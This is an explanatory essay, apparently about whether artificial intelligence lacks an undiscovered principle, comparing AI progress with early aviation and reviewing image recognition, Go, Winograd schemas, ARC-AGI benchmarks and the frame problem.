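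Griffiths's search for an "aerodynamics for cognition" sounds similar, but he wants the abstract mathematical principles that constrain intelligence, whether in a person or a machine. These constraints apply even if a builder doesn't know about them, just as air pushed on Lilienthal's wings before Kutta developed his theory. A machine could therefore satisfy Griffiths's principles before anyone had stated them, and people might discover them later by asking why it worked. If Brooks is right, however, researchers may be unable to build the machine until they have the missing idea.

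### The argument step by step

If one adds the comparison with flight to Brooks's suspicion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Models of perception, thought and life perform far worse than living things.
2. Wrong settings, too little complexity and too little computing power probably do not account for the whole difference.
3. So the models probably lack a principle that nobody has yet thought of.
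4. In aviation, people built gliders that flew before physicists agreed on how wings produce lift, and noticed adverse yaw only by flying them.
5. Intelligence resembles flight in this respect.
6. So people will probably discover the missing principle by building intelligent machines.

Brooks argued for the first three steps, though he said that a principle might be missing and that nobody could predict whether anyone would find it. The comparison with flight is a separate argument, so either could fail even if the other holds.

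Inferring a missing principle from poor performance requires ruling out other explanations, and Brooks did not rule out slow computers. His case against wrong settings also partly depends on computers being fast enough. Researchers could not easily have discovered the benefits of much larger networks without the computing power to train them, so their failure to find a good combination of settings by 2001 was weak evidence that none existed.

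A machine might also acquire the missing ingredient without anyone thinking of it. In the 2019 discussion, Griffiths called deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, a partial rebuke to human intuition, because these networks often find better ways of representing a problem than engineers can design. A network trained on millions of collisions might similarly come to store a number for each ball that served as its mass. Brooks had written that a new principle of perception would let people build programs that recognise objects in general. Even if that is true, people may not need the principle to build them. Machines have since become good at recognising objects, and at Go, a board game he said nobody could master by brute-force search alone.

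The versatility of human brains is a better reason to think that intelligence has general principles. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that much the same genes gave people brains that could chip hand axes and later design nuclear reactors. If every task needed its own principles, people would have had to evolve a new brain area for each invention. However, the supplement also describes principles that researchers already know, such as mathematical definitions of what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. Human versatility therefore suggests that there are principles to understand, but is little guide to how much about them remains undiscovered.

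The inference from aviation to intelligence relies mainly on one success story. The Wrights had a clear test of success, and they could measure lift in pounds. Researchers have no comparable measure of intelligence, so a machine might fail at some part of it without anyone noticing. Adverse yaw also needed no new physics, so aviation is a precedent only for discovering an overlooked requirement, rather than a new principle on the scale of computation.

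Understanding something and being able to build it do not always go together. Lilienthal flew without an accepted theory of lift, and astronomers cannot build a star even though they know why the Sun shines. These cases weaken a different argument that Brooks made using aircraft. In *What is it that makes something alive?*, he took the lack of living machines as evidence that nobody understands life, because everything else that people understand has led to machines, including machines that fly.

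### Did aeroplanes need an idea or an engine?

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo drew nearly the opposite lesson from flight. He was replying to people who thought that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly, must be far off because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood. He argued that brains would look this way even if a large and simple network could do the same work.

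Engineers can use more electricity to run a larger model, but a brain ten times as large would need about ten times as much energy and make birth even harder. Learning from ten times as much experience would take a much longer childhood, giving predators more chances to eat the child. Natural selection therefore favours intricate, efficient brains with many built-in instincts, whether or not intelligence requires these features.

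Suppose people would find the brain mysterious with a probability of 95 per cent if no simple design could match it, and 90 per cent if one could. Someone who starts with even odds between these possibilities and then learns that people do find it mysterious should move only to about 51 to 49. These figures are made up, but the shift will be small whenever the two probabilities are close. This weakens arguments from the strangeness of the brain more than it weakens Brooks's argument, which was based on the poor performance of models, but it makes his computing-power explanation more attractive.

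Kokotajlo thought the main obstacle to powered flight had been the engine. His research assistant graphed the power and weight of engines over time, and aeroplanes arrived at about the time that engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. In his view, the Wrights' ideas and experiments determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade in which it appeared. He argued that more power makes a working design easier to find because cruder designs will do, though he thought Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times as powerful. In the same way, he expected larger networks and longer training to reduce the number of new ideas that AI needs.

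He accepted that a property of the brain could still be a serious obstacle, but only if it was necessary for the kind of AI in question and researchers were unlikely to find it soon after they could build and train large enough networks. Aeroplanes never needed the energy efficiency of birds, so efficiency would have failed the first condition. They did need control, but people worked it out fairly quickly, so it would have failed the second.

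Kokotajlo applied his conditions to the fact that people learn from far fewer examples than machines do. An AI that ran a company might need to learn as quickly as a person, because otherwise it would make many expensive mistakes and its skills would be out of date by the time it acquired them. Researchers had already spent a long time trying to make machines learn that quickly, and might take decades to succeed. He thought the argument was good but was not convinced, partly because he had not checked its claims and partly because someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case about flight control.

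The second condition concerns how long AI will take to arrive. A property can fail this condition and still be a real discovery, as adverse yaw was. If researchers quickly find what their machines lack once those machines are large enough, that supports the idea that building reveals unknown requirements, even though it also means those requirements will not delay AI for long.

Kokotajlo called the evidence from flight weak and wanted someone to check other attempts to build something that nature already had. The graph covers one invention, and his assistant could not find figures for many of the engines. For steam engines they often had only the weight of the whole locomotive, and the figure for bird muscle came from a single species. His case is stronger because he guessed, before he saw the data, that power-to-weight ratio was the important quantity. But the 8,000-pound machine of the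 1890s, which could lift itself before anyone could steer it, suggests that control was also an obstacle for some years.

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, objected to the common saying that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. Early aviators did study birds. More importantly, aircraft designers aren't trying to match birds, whereas many AI researchers want to match or exceed people. An aeroplane beats a bird on speed, range and cargo, but anyone who wanted to build a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would have good reason to study birds closely.

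This reply is relevant to Kokotajlo's condition of necessity because the more closely a machine has to match a person or animal, the more of the brain's properties it is likely to need. Zador and colleagues proposed a demanding standard, by which an artificial beaver would have to build dams in a way indistinguishable from a real beaver's. Kokotajlo was considering AI that could transform the world, which it could do while remaining worse than people at many things. The objection also does not settle how quickly engineers would find the necessary properties. Its supporters agree with Brooks that AI lacks fundamental ingredients, but they expect to find them mainly by studying brains.

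### Making something without understanding it

Long before this exchange, the computer designer Daniel Hillis considered whether intelligence might simply emerge once enough parts were connected. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), he compared this to a snowflake, whose intricate shape follows from simple rules about water molecules. He called the idea seductive because it would let people build intelligence without first understanding it. But he warned that a builder could not learn from the word "emergence" what to connect or why it would work.

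Hillis therefore tried to estimate how large such a system would have to be. Experiments on memorising syllables suggested that people commit less than 100 bits per second to long-term memory. At that rate, someone who learned for sixteen hours a day until the age of twenty and forgot nothing would have stored less than 50 billion bits. Since real learning seemed much slower, he settled on about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, though he thought this could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. He also guessed that the machine would have to read its memory at about 100 billion bits per second. Ordinary computers were over a thousand times too slow, but his own Connection Machine, with 65,536 processors working at once, could reach that speed.

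By these estimates, one computer in 1988 already had enough memory and speed, so something else was missing. Hillis thought the key question was how much builders would need to understand. But the estimates may have been much too low. A language model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, although Hillis assumed the most compact storage possible.

Hillis believed that a little understanding could help a great deal. Programmers could reproduce whirlpools and turbulence with simplified particles that moved at a single speed on a hexagonal grid and bounced off one another. The particles were quite unlike real molecules, but their energy and number stayed constant, which was enough to produce realistic flow. Hillis added that the physicists who built the model already knew a lot about fluids, which had helped them decide what to leave out.

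He wrote a simulation in which programs for sorting numbers competed, combined and mutated over tens of thousands of generations. It produced very efficient programs, but he did not understand in detail how they worked, and he admitted that if the simulation had failed he would have had very little idea how to fix it. He expected to understand just as little about any intelligence that emerged in a similar way. If so, its builders would have a working machine but would still have to discover the principle behind it.

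## What happened where researchers said a principle was missing?

Rodney Brooks suspected that models of the mind lacked an idea nobody had imagined. No one can test that in general, but Brooks tied it to particular tasks, and other researchers designed tests that they thought no existing method could pass. Machines have since done well on all of these tasks and tests, so we can examine whether the successful systems used a new principle or old ideas with more computing power and data.

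### Recognising objects

In 2001 Brooks listed four things that vision programs could hardly do: separate objects from their background, understand facial expressions, tell living things from non-living ones, and recognise objects in general. He thought all four might require his "new mathematics", and doubted that going from three layers of units to five would help much.

Researchers came to measure object recognition with ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. In its yearly contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program's *top-5 error* was the share of photographs whose correct category was not among its five best guesses. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described a network now called AlexNet. It had eight layers and 60 million parameters, and they trained it on 1.2 million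 photographs. They reported a top-5 error of 17.0 per cent on photographs from the 2010 contest. A version they entered in the 2012 contest got 15.3 per cent, and the runner-up got 26.2 per cent.

Five of the layers were *convolutional*, meaning that a small grid of connection strengths slides across the picture and responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs. A three-by-three grid needs only nine connection strengths, while connecting every pixel of a grey picture 224 pixels square to an equally large layer would take about 2.5 billion. Kunihiko Fukushima had built a network of this kind around 1980, and in the 1990s banks were reading cheques with Yann LeCun's convolutional networks, which already had more than three layers. People had found a good combination of settings and used it for years on a narrow task, whereas Brooks had expected a much better combination to lead quickly to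 rapid progress.

AlexNet's makers did add some techniques that were recent or their own. They used a simpler rule for each unit's output, which made training faster, and randomly switched off units during training so that the network would not rely too heavily on any of them. They trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards. Their experiments suggested that they could improve the results simply by waiting for faster cards and larger collections of pictures. That fits Brooks's explanation that computers were too slow, but labelled data, which was not among his four explanations, was just as important.

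Adding more layers then stopped helping. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft compared ordinary networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. The deeper one got its first guess wrong more often, 28.5 per cent of the time against 27.9, and did worse even on the photographs used to train it. This was odd, because the deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and used its extra layers to pass the result along unchanged, but training failed to find that solution.

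The remedy was a *residual connection*, a shortcut that adds a group of layers' input to its output:

output = *x* + *F*(*x*)

Here *x* is the input and *F*(*x*) is the change that the layers compute. To pass the input along unchanged, they now need only learn to make *F*(*x*) zero. With these shortcuts, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.0 per cent. Networks of up to 152 layers became practical, and a combination of several reached a top-5 error of 3.57 per cent in the 2015 contest. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had practised on the categories, had an error of 5.1 per cent on a sample of the photographs. (Many of the categories are breeds of dog, which most people cannot tell apart.)

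Brooks was therefore wrong about layers. Whether he was right about a missing idea depends on whether the residual connection counts as one. It was a significant new idea, and adding layers alone could not replace it, but it solved a problem in training deep networks and has little to do with how objects look. It does not explain perception as he hoped a new mathematical notion would.

Machines can now also separate objects from their backgrounds. Meta's Segment Anything, a 2023 system trained on more than a billion outlines, traces almost any object a user clicks on. Current language models can answer questions about photographs, though less dependably than people. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a test of 544 elementary questions about text and images. The test checks whether a model gets small variations of a question right every time.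 One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google reports significant progress over six months, but invites people to submit everyday questions that models get wrong.

Networks have also differed from people in which features they rely on. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet would often label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, whereas people judged by shape. When shape and texture conflict, people choose the shape about 96 per cent of the time. Those networks did so in only a minority of cases, but a much larger network that Google described in 2023, with 22 billion parameters, did so 87 per cent of the time. Most of the difference went away with a larger network and more data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the early networks lacked a principle of shape.

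### Go

Brooks made a more precise prediction about Go. He wrote that even computers with the processing power of a human brain would not play a good game by brute-force search alone. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a Go player about 250, so looking four moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. It is also hard to tell who is winning an unfinished game of Go, because there is no simple equivalent of counting the pieces in chess.

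AlphaGo, which David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2016, used neural networks for both problems. They trained one network on 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the player's next move 57 per cent of the time. A copy of it became stronger by playing against itself, and they used the copy's games to train another network to estimate the chance of winning from any position. The search used the network trained only on human games to choose which moves to consider, because it worked better for this than the stronger copy. It judged the positions those moves led to by combining the estimated chance of winning with the results of quick trial games played to the end. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. Against Fan, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue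 had against Kasparov.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without any human games. A single network took in a position and produced both a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. At each step, the search followed the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*T* / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, *T* is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1, *T* is 16, and two moves each have a probability of 0.3. The search has tried the first move 11 times with an average result of 0.55, so its value is 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.65. It has tried the second 3 times with an average of 0.45, so its value is 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.75. The search therefore tries the second move next, despite its lower average, because it has tried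 that move fewer times.

After each game, training shifted the network's probabilities towards the moves the search had favoured, and its estimates towards the actual result. As the network improved, the search became stronger and gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

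Brooks was right about brute force. Nobody has made a strong Go program that relies on it, and AlphaGo Zero also needed its search. When its developers switched the search off, the final version lost more than 2,000 points on the Elo scale, a rating system for players. (A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.) But these results give little support to his larger suspicion. Arthur Samuel's draughts program had already learned to evaluate positions in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon network had reached expert level in the early 1990s. The best candidate for a new idea is a method researchers developed in 2006, which builds up a search from many sampled games. It was useful, but a programmer in 2001 would have understood it quickly.

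Later programs had a strange weakness. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games. It won largely by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a threat that KataGo did not defend against until too late. A strong amateur learned the trick and beat the program without a computer's help. People who saw these games found it hard to believe that a good player could miss the threat. KataGo had evidently learned to win without learning something that ordinary players know about whether a group of stones is safe.

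### Common sense

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too big", people can easily tell that "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so readers seem to need some knowledge of trophies, suitcases and how one thing fits inside another.

Such a pair is called a *Winograd schema*, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972. In 2012, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made up of these schemas. They tried to exclude sentences that a program could answer just by knowing which words tend to occur together. They thought a program that got the rest right would very probably be doing something people would call thinking. At a contest in 2016, the best program scored 58 per cent in the opening round, where guessing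 would give 50 per cent. That was far too low to advance.

Researchers could attempt the test with a language model by replacing "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and checking which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le got about 64 per cent this way. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 71 per cent a year later, and Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90 per cent by further training a model on tens of thousands of similar sentences. None of these researchers gave their programs a theory of containers. The improvement came from larger models, more text and training on the same kind of question.

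*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), which Davis and Morgenstern later wrote with others, accepted that machines had beaten the test but not that they had common sense. It therefore gave up the inference on which the test was based. There was independent evidence that the scores were misleading, although this change of position can look like moving the goalposts. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) counted an answer as correct only if the model also got the other sentence of the pair right, and found that popular models without special training then did no better than chance. We can't infer much about current models from a result this old, but it shows that a model could score highly in 2019 with very little knowledge of why trophies do or do not fit.

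The argument for a missing principle has a weakness similar to the designers' mistake. The designers could not think of a way to answer the questions without understanding them, and took this as a reason to believe that no such way existed.

### Puzzles nobody has practised

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, tried to avoid this problem by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills from what it already has, rather than as skill itself. He argued that a developer can give a system skill at almost any task through enough practice or built-in knowledge. His test, ARC, therefore uses puzzles that are new to whoever takes it. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, such as filling every enclosed space with yellow. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The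 puzzles require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can be counted.

Chollet thought language models were a dead end on the way to *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In March 2025 it introduced a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, which it presented as a way to find abilities that do not appear automatically from "scaling up" (ARC Prize, 2025). Language models without extra training in reasoning solved none of the puzzles, and models with it scored below 10%, although each puzzle had been solved by at least two people.

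By December 2025 the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent, according to ARC Prize. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 90.4 per cent for a later Anthropic model.

At least two kinds of change came between the failures and these scores. Developers began to train models by rewarding written reasoning that led to correct answers. People also built refinement loops, as *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls them, in which a program proposes a solution, tests it on the puzzle's examples, and uses the errors to revise it. Both go beyond enlarging a network and its supply of text, so Chollet's foundation had some reason to say that scaling alone would not be enough. But both are forms of learning or search that would not have surprised a researcher in 2001.

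Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a third approach, a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules that account for the examples. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for well under a cent each. Combined with the neural network that had won the 2025 contest with 24 per cent, it scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard. The paper is self-published, and the program is far behind the best models. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea of a single missing ingredient, because very different methods solved some of the same puzzles and did better together.

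ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games. The player receives no instructions and must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans scored 100 per cent and the leading AI models 0.26 per cent. Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI (Semafor, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*).

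The improvement took four months. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. Anthropic did not explain the gain, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that the company may have collected data and trained the model for this kind of task. If so, the games were more familiar to the model than to the people who tried them.

OpenAI found a different reason for low scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. The official *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game, did not keep the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI's own harness kept it and condensed long conversations to fit the model's input. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game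 in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. Its overall score rose to 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Someone who had seen only the official score might have looked for a missing principle of exploration, when much of the trouble was that the harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's next model on two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. It scored 99.9 per cent, at a lower cost, on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7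 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best result on the Standard one. News reports exaggerated the advance by comparing the 99.9 per cent with an older model's score on the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits of its own coverage. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a higher score on either harness.

ARC Prize had also expected models to need many more moves than people, even when they finished a game. It had recorded how many moves about 500 members of the public took. Astra, running on the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had been wrong about what would continue to separate people from machines.

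Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation pointed out that the real world is much more open-ended. Its refusal was consistent with its announcement at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, unlike the retreat that followed the Winograd test.

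### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of how machines learn from rewards), offered a general explanation of such cases in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers build their own understanding of a task into a program, which helps at first. Then progress slows, while computing keeps getting cheaper. Eventually a more general method that can use the extra computation overtakes the program. The two methods that do this best are search and learning. Sutton found the lesson bitter because researchers like to think that their insights into chess, speech or vision make the machine work.

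The essay describes the history above rather well. AlexNet beat programs that relied on carefully designed descriptions of edges and textures. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat the version that used them. Language models passed the Winograd test without anyone writing down the facts of everyday life. The essay is less useful for prediction, because it gives no deadline for the general method to win. A researcher who is stuck cannot learn from it whether to wait for faster computers or look for a better idea.

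Brooks answered within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that image recognition, one of Sutton's main examples, depended on convolution, which people designed because they knew an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this would need far more computation.

Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google ran something close to a test of this in 2020. Their *vision transformer* has almost no built-in knowledge of how pictures are arranged. It cuts a picture into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. It did somewhat worse than residual networks of similar size when trained on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, but better when trained on 300 million photographs. Brooks was right that convolution saves a great deal of learning, but enough data can replace it, as Sutton claimed.

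But the vision transformer depended on other human ideas. It has residual connections, and it replaces convolution with *attention*, a method for combining information from different parts of the input. To process the word "it" in the sentence about the trophy, the network gives every available token a relevance score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of what the tokens contribute. If "trophy" scores 2, "suitcase" scores 0, and we ignore the other words, "trophy" gets a weight of e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and "suitcase" gets about 0.12. Researchers introduced attention for translation in 2014 because earlier networks had to compress a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before translating it. In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google built the *transformer*, a network based on attention. It suited the available chips because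 it processes all the tokens of a training text at once, and most language models now use this design.

One can therefore reply to Sutton that residual connections, attention and learned evaluation were the missing ideas, and that computing power was of little use without them. The 34-layer network without shortcuts is good evidence for this, since it used more computation than the 18-layer one and did worse. Sutton could agree, because he argued against building in knowledge of a particular subject and never claimed that computation works without methods. These ideas contain hardly any such knowledge. Residual connections, for example, helped with photographs and also improved AlphaGo by more than 600 Elo points.

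That generality makes them better candidates for Brooks's unimagined principle than anything specific to vision would be. But Brooks had hoped for an idea comparable to computation, and a shortcut that makes deep networks easier to train is much less than that. His distinction between wrong settings and a missing idea is also blurry, because adding more layers is a change of setting that needed a new idea to work.

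Machines may pass these tests without doing what people do. George (2017), in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, compares the successes of deep learning to a catapult built by a flight researcher who has ignored birds. A catapult is useful and can send things through the air, but nobody would learn how to land from it. His team changed the screen brightness for a network that reportedly played the video game *Breakout* at human level. The network then played much worse, although the change would not affect a person.

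The claim that a machine cannot do a task without a missing principle is a prediction that can fail, and in these cases it mostly did. Objecting that the machine did the task the wrong way preserves the suspicion that something about human intelligence is still unknown, but the objector then has to specify what the right way would let the machine do. George specified that a fair comparison with people should require learning from few examples, coping with conditions unlike those in training, and taking on new tasks. *Breakout* required none of these. ARC-AGI-3 comes much closer, since the games are new to the player and the score depends on how few moves it needs, so Astra's result is harder to dismiss as success by the wrong method than the earlier ones. ARC Prize's replays show the model keeping track of the games in its own compact algebraic shorthand, with coordinates and numbered mechanisms,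 which is not how most people play. Counting moves cannot establish whether the model's method and people's have anything important in common.

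## Which requirements of thinking were noticed only when machines failed at them?

Machines have passed most of the tests that researchers thought would require a new principle, but their earlier failures may still have helped people discover things about minds that had long gone unnoticed. The example philosophers discuss most began when researchers tried to describe a telephone call in logic.

### The frame problem

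In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to express everyday knowledge in mathematical logic, so that a program could prove a plan would work before carrying it out. They described the world as a sequence of *situations*, each the complete state of the world at one moment, with actions leading from one situation to another. One of their plans was to start a conversation with someone by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it.

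They started from the facts that the caller had a telephone book and a telephone, and that the other person was in the book and at home. They also had rules that looking up a listed number gives the caller the number, and that dialling it starts a conversation if the other person is at home. But these premises did not prove that the caller could start a conversation by looking up the number and then dialling it, because they did not rule out that looking up the number made the telephone disappear or sent the other person out of the house. To complete the proof, they had to add that the caller still has the telephone, and the other person is still at home, after the caller looks up the number.

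Researchers call such statements *frame axioms*, and the *frame problem* is how to avoid writing out a huge number of them. A program that knows about 50 actions and 200 facts has 10,000 combinations of an action and a fact. If each action changes three facts, 150 of those combinations are changes, and the program may need a frame axiom for each of the other 9,850. Adding one more action could require almost 200 more.

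Some early planning programs avoided this work by assuming that an action changes only what its description mentions. But actions can have side effects that their descriptions omit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard also moves the spoon resting in it, which a description of taking a cup would probably not mention. Ordinary logic also handles exceptions badly, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If a program has proved that a ball keeps its colour when someone moves it, the program cannot withdraw that conclusion when it is later told that the ball went into a pot of paint.

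Researchers therefore developed logics in which a program can assume that things stay the same and revise that assumption later. But some of these logics failed on an example that Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described in 1987. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a man. The man should die, but the logics equally allowed a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives. Each story has one exception to the rule that things stay the same, so a program that looks for the fewest exceptions cannot choose between them. Researchers took years to find logics that avoid such mistakes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, the technical problem is now more or less solved.

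### Is it a problem for minds or only for logic?

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1984) used the term "frame problem" for the broader problem of how any thinker finds the relevant part of what it knows in time to act on it. He imagined a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room. It knows the bomb is also on the wagon, but it hasn't worked out that moving the wagon will move the bomb too.

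Its designers build a new robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot finishes proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They then build one that separates relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. This robot is still outside the room, listing thousands of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off again.

Dennett argued that better knowledge would not have saved the robots. Even if one of them knew the correct probability of every result of its actions, including a 0.997 probability that the bomb would stay on the wagon, it would still have to find that fact among all the others. He therefore denied that the frame problem was just the old problem of induction, which concerns what we can justifiably expect on the basis of past experience.

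Daniel Dennett thought AI had uncovered a deep problem that was "accessible in principle but unnoticed by generations of philosophers". The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, for instance, explained expectation by habit. On this account, a child who is spanked for taking cookies comes to connect the cookie jar with pain and leaves it alone. Dennett objected that this relies on what the idea of pain means to us, and does not explain how something in the child's head makes her hold back instead of blinking or reciting poetry. Programmers cannot leave out this mechanism, because a computer initially has no knowledge, not even that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle.

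The frame problem is an odd example of learning from a machine's failure, because Dennett's robots were imaginary and McCarthy and Hayes found the difficulty in a proof on paper. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy (1985) agreed that understanding the mind requires thinking about actual mechanisms, but did not think philosophers needed to write programs. As with adverse yaw, someone could have worked out the problem on paper, but people seem to have noticed it only because they were trying to design something that worked.

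There is a good argument that the frame problem belongs to one kind of design. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, says the problem began as a technical annoyance in a particular system of logic. Rodney Brooks's robots of the 1980s did not have it, because they checked their sensors instead of maintaining an internal description of the world. Wheeler, in *Cognition in Context*, attributes a more general version of this argument to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who traced the problem partly to the assumption that representations of the world guide intelligent behaviour.

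Yet Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, thought Brooks had avoided the problem without solving it. Brooks's robots responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings, so they never had to work out what mattered as circumstances changed. People do have to work this out, since a spoon in a cup matters to someone about to pour tea but hardly to someone counting cups. So the 10,000 statements are specific to logic, but any versatile thinker has to pick out what is relevant.

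Dreyfus also denied that AI researchers were the first to notice this. He credited Martin Heidegger, a German philosopher of the early twentieth century, who had argued that one cannot describe the everyday world by listing bare facts and then attaching a use to each. For Heidegger, a hammer is what it is because of its relation to nails, building, and the skill of the person holding it. Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, proposed giving programs "frames", which were descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that listed the facts that normally matter. According to Dreyfus, Heidegger's teacher Edmund Husserl had already proposed the same structure under the same name. Dreyfus thought it could not work, because a program would need another frame to recognise that it was at a birthday party, another to choose that one, and so on.

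Heidegger and Husserl arguably saw that relevance is difficult to account for, but they did not ask how a mechanism could find the relevant facts in time to act on them, or how many statements it would need. Dennett pointed out that Dreyfus's 1972 book against AI did not mention the frame problem by name, though many of its criticisms came close to it. AI added a precise version of one part of the relevance problem and a reason to care about how long a solution takes.

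Language models make the broader problem look less mysterious. A model can infer that the caller still has a telephone without a list of what stays the same. With 100,000 tokens in the prompt, a standard transformer's attention method compares each new token with all 100,000, which is fast enough because the chips make many comparisons at once. Dennett had thought that an intelligent system must choose what to consider without going through everything, but a transformer does go through everything in its prompt. This does not explain how the model finds the right knowledge in its parameters, which do not contain a list of facts to check.

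### Seeing and moving

A plan from MIT in July 1966 gives some support to Marr's memory that his colleagues underestimated vision. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) wanted summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". This goal was only slightly less ambitious than the one in the popular story, in which the laboratory expected a student to solve computer vision over the summer. Papert chose the project partly because the workers could divide it into pieces and work on them separately.

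The programs were meant to divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the regions and eventually name the objects. The group planned to start in July with balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, against a plain background. In August it would add objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then tools and cups.

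Cups remained difficult for computer vision for much longer than Papert's timetable suggested, as Marr's account of missing and false outlines shows. Vision was still a major part of the laboratory's work in December 1970, when *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970) gave it its own section. That alone does not show that the summer's work failed, since laboratories also continue projects that go well.

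Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. In 1979, his own robot cart at Stanford had taken about five hours to cross a room full of chairs, because it stopped for ten minutes or more after every metre to work out where things were.

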